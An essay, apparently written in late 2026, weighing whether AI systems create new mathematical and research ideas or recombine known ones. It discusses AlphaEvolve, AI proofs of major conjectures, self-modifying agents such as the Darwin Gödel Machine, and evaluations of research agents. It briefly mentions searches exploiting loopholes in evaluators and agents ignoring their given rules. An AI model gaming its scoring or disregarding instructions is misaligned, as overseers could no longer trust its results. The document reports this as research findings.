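AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. Its user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that can score any version. The system then repeats four steps:

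1. It picks a program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few other good ones as inspiration.
2. A language model proposes a change to the program.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database, which favors high scores but keeps some variety.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

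AlphaEvolve did this indirectly. Mathematicians already knew that every such method corresponds to a way of splitting a certain three-dimensional array into simple pieces, one for each multiplication, and they had programs that searched for these splittings by making small numerical improvements. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program of this kind, and the evaluator scored each version by the smallest number of pieces it could reach.

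AlphaEvolve's forerunner, DeepMind's 2023 system FunSearch, used a language model and an evaluator in much the same way. It found a record-size set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. The researchers had to write the evaluators carefully, because the search would exploit any loophole in the scoring.

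Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, objects that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search a space whose type the problem has already fixed. Someone asks for a set, sequence or construction of a known kind, and the system finds a good one. This fairly describes the matrix result, because people had already worked out what kind of object a multiplication method corresponds to, and the search found a better example.

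A later AI result on matrix multiplication doesn't fit this description. Applied recursively, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps for n×n matrices, and AlphaEvolve's takes about n^2.79. Other methods had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, though only for impractically large matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the 13-page proof shows indirectly that fast methods must exist, without giving one. Xie also found that the proof follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which it doesn't cite, but extends it with an inequality that had no clear precedent.

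### The Unique Games Conjecture

That proof was part of a release on October 6 covering 372 problems. The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and many constraints, each linking two variables so that knowing one value tells you the other. For example, a constraint might require x to be three more than y, counting around a clock. If every constraint can be satisfied, the puzzle is easy, because you can pick a value for one variable and follow the links. The unique games conjecture implies that when only nearly all the constraints can be satisfied, say 99%, even finding a solution that satisfies 1% of them can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

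The proof translates logic problems into such puzzles. If the logic problem has a solution, some solution to the puzzle satisfies nearly all its constraints; otherwise, none satisfies more than a few. The translation needs a special code for writing down answers and random noise for testing them. The noise must rarely change the values read from a correct encoding but often disturb any pattern that depends on too many independent features of the input.

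Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, read the paper the night it came out. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code was neither of the two she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results.

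Xie agrees that the code is new but finds that most of the rest is not. The proof starts from a well-known hardness result by Johan Håstad. It uses a theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra unchanged, and twice applies a standard way of making a puzzle harder by repeating it. In 2018, Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose but couldn't make it work with the other steps. The AI proof keeps the simple test and changes the noise. Even the new code has familiar parts, including a rule that turns three numbers into their three pairwise products, the lines of a finite geometry, and a construction that nests copies of the code inside each other.

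According to OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, the conjecture came up as a subgoal while the model was working on a prompt about the limits of a standard approximation method. This is mildly interesting because choosing subgoals is part of what makes a task open-ended. But every expert knew that the conjecture would settle such questions, so the model didn't have to invent the subgoal.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists had also been making progress, and that rumors of the AI proof in September led them to rush out a milestone result.

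### What else was new in October?

Xie used AI readings to sort the results on 38 of the 372 problems. An idea counted as new if the readings found no precedent for it, even if all its parts were classical. The table gives three examples, all with proofs in Lean.

| Result | What the proof reused | What seems to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Five colors are not enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always differ. | Results on the long-run behavior of moving systems, and on colorings with measurable areas | A proof that if any such coloring exists, there is also one with measurable areas |
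| Thompson's group F, a much-studied group of transformations, has no averaging rule that its own operations leave unchanged. | A 1983 theorem about maps on infinite-dimensional spaces | The use of that theorem on a question about groups |
| A graph that needs many colors need not contain equally many connected clusters that all touch one another. | Methods from combinatorics, information theory and network flow | An algebraic rule for deciding which pairs of points to leave unjoined |

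The coloring proof is the best of these for comparing the two views. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colors by finding a set of 1,581 points that can't be colored with four. An obvious way to rule out five is to search for a larger set. The AI proof instead changes the description of the problem, as the colored squares did for Newell and Simon's checkerboard, and never produces such a set. Mathematicians had studied measurable colorings for decades, but as a possibly separate problem.

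These verdicts are provisional because the readers could compare each proof only with the literature they examined. They found several proofs that reconstructed a published idea without citing it. Xie also found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two far-reaching frameworks in modern geometry.

Gangloff argued in August that recombination is naturally good at finding examples and counterexamples but poorly suited to reorganizing a subject. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had already pointed out that language models could also prove difficult general statements. Gowers doubted that they were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would then have produced a flood of results. Such a flood came eight weeks later, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78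 counterexamples among the 372 results (21%).

This weakens Gangloff's argument about what recombination can do. It doesn't refute the claim about concepts, because a general proof can use old concepts, and people had chosen the problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. It implies that a standard formula predicts the number of primes below X with an error not much larger than √X.

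Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas, one of them new, from a much simpler "toy" problem. He guided Claude, Anthropic's AI, to a setting where the same combination might work. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof is based on one by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem about polynomials. Stepanov built a polynomial in which each solution of the original equation counts as a zero many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Taking derivatives detects these repeated zeros, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, which makes the method hard to use on the primes.

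The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, a known way to turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one more repetition of a zero. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing a chain of √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes below a million. He expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

His account leaves it unclear who first thought of chaining the lifts, since he says ideas from the toy problem "led us" to it. His timeline also begins with an AI result on Stepanov's method that another company, OpenAI, announced on October 6. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that the same release had already shown that the solutions lie within 3/8 of the line. So the work drew on 150 years of human number theory and at least one recent idea from a machine.

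In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that people have misread the achievement, because current AI could not have done it alone and the proof need not be technically innovative. Alpöge's own account supports the point about human guidance, at least for this proof. Marcus's doubt about innovation is harder to reconcile with a step that left an expert in awe, though outside specialists haven't yet had time to say much about the details.

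The form of the proof makes this question hard to answer, because a checker can establish that a theorem is true long before anyone can say which of the ideas behind it are new. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) that a proof that passed the computer's checks would very likely satisfy him too, but that he didn't yet understand this one.

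### A search over ideas

A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is the most literal example of the search view. The conjecture is about formulas of limited complexity that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if the number varies appreciably, at least one bit must appreciably affect it. One consequence is that an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a quantum computer on most inputs for a broad class of yes-or-no problems.

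*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a system that ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. The instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised each other's work. Turturean chose the problem and built the system, and Lean checked the result.

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof in four main steps and relates them to earlier work. One step resembles a classical inequality about how much a function can vary, and another is closely related to a lemma by David Reimer. Such links are to be expected from a search that starts with known methods, but experts can relate most human proofs to earlier work too.

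A machine proof can also use ideas from a distant field. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which it grows faster than that. According to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the model used ideas from algebraic number theory, which has no obvious connection to the problem. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative for this reason and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

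Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, thinks a key ingredient of such successes is that the models have taken in all past mathematics, which no person can do. This resembles the very large memory that Simon identified in 1973 as the missing ingredient.

### More records from an old technique

A reliable evaluator doesn't always lead to new methods. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. A simple geometric rule can use known solutions where x and y are both fractions to produce more of them. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others with this rule. A computer can check that solutions are independent, so it can confirm a new record for rank.

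Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and no finite list of records can show that they don't. Settling the question will probably take a new idea, and the searches haven't produced one. In this case AI has only extended a known method. That is weak evidence that AI will always be limited to known methods, because there is little reason to abandon a technique that is still producing records.

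### What would make an idea new?

Gangloff concedes that every new definition consists, at some level, of existing parts. If that made a definition mere recombination, human mathematicians would never have created anything either. Xie's standard avoids this problem because a new whole can have classical parts. The code in the Unique Games proof is both a recombination and new by that standard.

Gangloff suggests a stricter test. A new counterexample is usually long and specific to one problem, whereas a new concept is usually short and makes other results possible. Galois's idea of attaching a group of permutations to an equation easily passes this test. He used it to explain which fifth-degree equations have solutions in terms of roots, and mathematicians have used groups ever since. Creating such a concept is close to what Boden called transformational creativity.

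Xie has already reused a lemma from one of OpenAI's October proofs, which concerns the size of circuits with three layers, to derive a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers from three up. This is a small example of reuse, since a lemma is less than a concept and the new result is close to the old one. But Gangloff's test can only work in retrospect, and these proofs are two months old. Gangloff calls the claim that machines can't create new concepts a bet, which will lose if a system proposes a new category of object that is later vindicated by its consequences.

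A machine can't establish that a theorem is new by checking that it is missing from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Mathlib omits trivial facts that nobody bothered to add and many published theorems that nobody has translated into Lean. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers this test and describes a system that tries to do better, but nothing yet checks novelty as reliably as Lean checks correctness.

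People also dispute who deserves credit. In September, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to produce a result about fluids, and Buckmaster gave much of the credit to ideas from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, thinks mathematicians should greet a new idea from a language model with communal pride, since it comes out of what they have built together. That seems fair, but an idea that comes out of shared work can still be new.

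### Does Lean fix the ontology?

Lean accepts only proofs built from a fixed set of logical rules. An open-world critic could say that its ontology is therefore predefined, and that no machine proof in Lean can introduce a new category.

But this wide sense of "predefined" would rule out human discoveries too. One can define a group in Lean in a few lines without mentioning groups beforehand, as a set with an operation that satisfies certain equations, yet Galois's concept was new when he introduced it.

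A search would still need a way to tell that definition from the useless ones, and it could score definitions partly by their usefulness. Suppose a pattern of 500 symbols appears 200 times in a library of proofs, taking up 100,000 symbols. Defining it once and giving it a five-symbol name cuts the total to about 1,500. A program could look for the definitions that save the most space, although some of these would be convenient abbreviations of little interest.

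Gangloff's example of Alan Turing is harder for the search view to explain. In 1936, Turing turned the work of a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object. Gangloff argues that Turing first had to see that mathematics could be about a person doing sums, and that he did not simply choose the best of several possible formalizations of computing. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about clerks, but in Gangloff's view they have no reason to single out that practice.

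No experiment has properly tested whether machine mathematics recombines known methods or creates new ones. Most of the famous AI results answer questions that people had already asked, so they provide little evidence about whether a machine would ask a good one. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished problems, offers no concrete proposals for measuring whether such systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

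### Fields without a checker

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". In many subjects, answers can't be definitely tested.

*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) analyzes 627 legal clauses that AI agents proposed for a world of AI agents. Most adapted a familiar legal idea, such as privacy, bodily integrity or the ban on slavery, to a being whose state others can copy and edit. The study measured each clause's distance from two bodies of human law and found the distances spread fairly evenly from near to far. But a clause can be far from existing law because it is original or because it is foolish, so distance alone doesn't show originality.

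Results are similar in machine-learning research, where *TasteVal* (2026) sorted 540 experiments proposed by AI and found none with a major component missing from the literature. The code in the Unique Games proof would probably have counted as such a component. This difference fits the search view's prediction that good evaluators matter, though famous open problems also demand new ideas and routine experiments don't.

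Without an automatic checker, people have to do much more work to weed out failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues, so about ten in eleven attempts produced nothing worth releasing. If proofs are written in Lean, a computer can reject the bad ones with almost no human effort. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and nobody had done this for the October release when Leech and colleagues wrote about it four days later. If the same system wrote 4,000 legal doctrines, lawyers would have to read them all to find the good ones, and they might not agree on which those were.

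## Can AI improve AI when no score guides it?

AI research is useful for comparing the two routes because only some of it can be scored automatically. When a programmer changes a coding agent, which is a language model set up to read, write and run code, a set of test problems shows whether the change helped. No such test exists for whether a research question was worth asking or when to give up on it. Clune's proposal that search could produce general AI therefore depends on how much of the work can be scored, and on whether anything else can guide the rest.

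### Searching over agent designs

An agent usually consists of a language model and a program that controls what the model does and when. Researchers have found many building blocks for such programs, including step-by-step reasoning, self-criticism, debate between copies of the agent, memory and looking things up. Someone still has to decide how to combine these, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the designer's ingenuity then limits what the agent can do.

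Some of the same researchers had already automated that decision in a system called Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS). A meta-agent writes other agents, tests them on a benchmark, and uses the results to write better ones. This is Newell and Simon's generator and test, with a language model as the generator. The meta-agent does not change its own program, which people wrote.

### An agent that edits its own code

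Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code, so there is no separate designer. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical. For example, a new testing tool might help one agent and hinder another. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change without a proof and measures the result.

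It starts with an archive that contains a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent that scores 40% and has four working children is roughly as likely a choice as one that scores 20% and has two.
2. It goes through the parent's record on the benchmark and describes a feature that might help.
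3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The new agent goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix problems in existing software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a form of peer review. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes. It also did worse when it always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, which supports Stanley and Lehman's case for keeping intermediate steps that don't yet look useful.

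Eighty tries is very few for a space that includes every possible Python program, so most of the narrowing must have come from the language model's proposals. Such informed search weakens Byrnes's objection about cost. But Byrnes was talking about learning algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed one. The models inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, stayed as their developers had trained them. An agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training is expensive. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed.

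Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the experiment's coding benchmark probably also gets better at improving itself. Most research lacks this overlap, as would an experiment that scored agents on their poetry.

### Editing the improvement procedure

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to make self-improvement work outside coding. They trace part of the limitation to the second step of the loop, where a human-written procedure decides what the agent should improve next. Another agent could improve that procedure, but then something would have to improve that agent, and so on without end. A hyperagent avoids this by combining two parts in one editable program. One part does the task, and the other can change either part, including itself.

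Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, although nobody had designed them for coding. They also improved substantially at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and at designing rewards for training simulated robots. The gains persisted on tasks the search had not used. The Darwin Gödel Machine struggled at both predicting acceptance and designing rewards unless people customized it.

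Some of what the hyperagents learned was general, such as giving themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then took hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes. This is good evidence that a search can find better ways to search, as well as tricks for a particular benchmark.

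| System | What the search could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The agents that do the tasks | The meta-agent and the benchmark |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | The language model, the procedure for choosing improvements, the choice of parents and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for improving it | The language model, the choice of parents (in the main experiments), the tasks and the scoring |

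People chose the score in all three systems. Even the hyperagents that reviewed papers were scored on how well they matched decisions that conferences had already made. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its experiments don't show that improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

### Two research questions without a score

To find out what happens without a score, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

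One question was whether the personas of language models, their stable patterns of behavior, consist of separate traits that someone could control by changing a model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. Without access to the right answers, the alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate and stay quiet when the data had changed harmlessly.

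Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in model credits, rented graphics processors and full access to the web. It could hand work to other agents and ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six because both agents had finished with papers that their own AI reviews rejected.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented computers that kept crashing. People supplied passwords and repaired a bug in the software that ran the agents. This part went better than most of the collaborators had expected. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven thought the agents would get stuck in technical errors.

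The papers were bad. On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a two and the alarm paper got a one. David Africa, an author of the original personas paper, called the agent's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed.

Both authors thought that the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. One agent also produced a minor result of possible interest, that training a model on the style of misbehavior alone didn't make it misbehave more broadly. The trouble came after the first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

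- The agents misjudged what would count as good research. They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism. When a review attacked the design of an experiment, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
- They didn't go back far enough. The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never took a fundamentally new one, although it had more than four days left.
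- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half their credits unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They lost track of their instructions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The researchers repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding software. This time, whenever the agent stopped early, an outer program gave it a new review and sent it back to work. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one or writing the paper. It improved on the earlier runs by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, but it still made no new contribution, so stopping too soon can't have been the only problem.

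### How much do two bad papers show?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers is also a very small sample. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they say this could have affected the design and the interpretation. The software bug made one agent lose its context fourteen times and the other five times. The instructions required a paper, which may have encouraged the alarm agent to write up a negative result when it had nothing better.

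None of this makes the papers look much better, because some of the faults, such as the unspent money and the extra pages, are plain facts. What caused the faults is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues describe a lack of creativity and judgment, but some of their collaborators blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on an early conclusion. Functional fixedness, the habit of seeing a thing only in its usual role, is another possible cause, and it may also have held people back on the *MacGyver* problems.

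Both the moderate open-world view and the search view predicted a lag of this kind. A supporter of search would point out that the agents explored very little. They had the tools to start again with a fresh copy that had no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely did so. A search that made ten separate attempts and kept the best might have done better, provided there was a way to identify the best one.

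The models have also improved since then. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't get a fair result from Fable 5 at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research.

### The same model with a score to aim for

Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected papers, did much better on research tasks that had a score. In *TasteVal*, a model proposes machine learning experiments and interprets their results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The benchmark compares the computing time that the model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

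Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, so it needed about a fifth more compute than the best expert on each task. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.45 to 1.78, but a model near that level is a capable experimenter. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 and cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts were 24 researchers, many recently at leading laboratories, and they could not use AI to design their experiments.

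The score may not fully explain the striking contrast with the shadow evaluations, because the *TasteVal* tasks are also shorter and their designers chose them to be easy to check. To isolate the effect of the score, the researchers made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which they told the model that a hidden score existed but didn't explain how it worked or show the model its results.

| Multiplier on the same four tasks | With the score | Without the score |
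|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Without the score, both multipliers fell by half or more. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

Without a score, the models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. An algorithm can therefore supply its own evaluator, at least when people have already defined the task, and the newer model seems to have been better at this.

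Deciding what the task is may be the harder part. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research judgment, distinguishes strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste includes choosing a problem and noticing which oddities deserve attention, while tactical taste covers designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* measures only tactical taste. The shadow evaluations also gave the agents a problem, but the agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when an approach had failed.

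Both studies found that AI agents relied on too little evidence. In *TasteVal*, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. The agents in the shadow evaluations also drew large conclusions from small tests. This habit looks fairly easy to correct by telling agents to repeat their experiments, though an instruction alone might not be enough, since the shadow agents ignored several rules they had been given.

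*TasteVal* found no inventions among the AI experiments, but it found none among the human experts' submissions either, which weakens the result as evidence against machine creativity. About 72% of the human submissions combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. A short task with a clear score seldom requires anyone to invent a new method, so the result can't show whether people would have an advantage on tasks that do.

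Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reach the level of a good human result, has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of speeding up.

### Research work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents affect its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

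The agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a trained model for its users. Whether a machine can check the work doesn't fully explain this gap, because the code that runs a model can be tested for speed and correct output, so it should suit search fairly well. It may still be hard to write because it has to work with a large existing system, or because a full test is slow.

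The totals are also hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn to avoid tasks the agents are bad at, which would exaggerate it.

An earlier set of OpenAI data is more relevant to open-ended research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that between January and August 2026, agents took on more work in several stages of research, including writing code and running experiments, but still rarely did high-level planning. That may be because the agents plan badly, or because researchers like to choose their own projects. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. The figures show AI doing more of the work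 on research that people have set up.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

If AI were already making important discoveries about AI, one might expect to see it in the models. In November, OpenAI published a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, for 13 of its models. It is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

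Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. OpenAI took the text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated the trend for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

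The change is large, but the curve doesn't show who or what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as the product of two years of research. Solving the scaling problem could have let the company use all of that research, and more computing power, at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

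There is a similar dispute about whether AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes an earlier METR report as evidence that AI labor has already about doubled the speed of progress, but adds that a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow progress later. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Coding agents were too weak to explain that change, which came with the introduction of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's speedup a year or so later may be a delayed effect of the same change in training.

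These explanations can all be partly true, and public data can't yet separate them. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

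More recently, the reverse happened when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke from its old trend but two broad measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes this gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

Loss matters to the dispute between the two routes because it is itself a score. A program can compute it automatically, and a researcher who finds a better way to train a model can see it fall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki also expects that AI could help produce a burst of new training methods as early as 2027. That would be a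 great success for search and could produce models that are better at open-ended work, but finding those methods would still be research with a good evaluator.

### Can research judgment become an evaluator?

People have had to stand in for a missing score since the first programs that improved their own methods. In the early 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which could rewrite its own rules of thumb. According to Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who acted as the evaluator by interpreting the results and removing unproductive rules.

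AI reviewers could replace a score, and those in the shadow evaluations did fairly well. They noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, though they listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could train agents to satisfy the reviewer. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

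Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A program trained on many such decisions might average out some of the noise, but a mismatch with any one decision would still be weak evidence that the program was wrong.

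To get a cleaner signal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only an estimated 53% of comparisons between two proposals, barely better than chance. After discussion, and counting only judgments the researchers felt strongly about, agreement rose to 68%. It reached 77% when the analysis was also limited to pairs with a large difference in scores.

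On the 92 pairs that remained, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, possibly because it put less weight on how closely each proposal answered its question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model couldn't search the web, so both might do better with more time and information.

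If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 25 judgments would be right about 85% of the time. But 25 copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make a wrong answer look more certain. A search makes this worse because it selects whatever the judge scores highly, including bad ideas that the judge overrates.

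Results, when available, are a better standard than opinions. *TasteVal* asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without seeing the results. Guessing that each score will equal the last gives a baseline error, and random variation sets a minimum error. The models have closed about half the gap between the two. A model that predicts well can skip experiments that would have failed. Developers can clearly turn this part of research judgment into an evaluator, but only where each experiment ends in a score.

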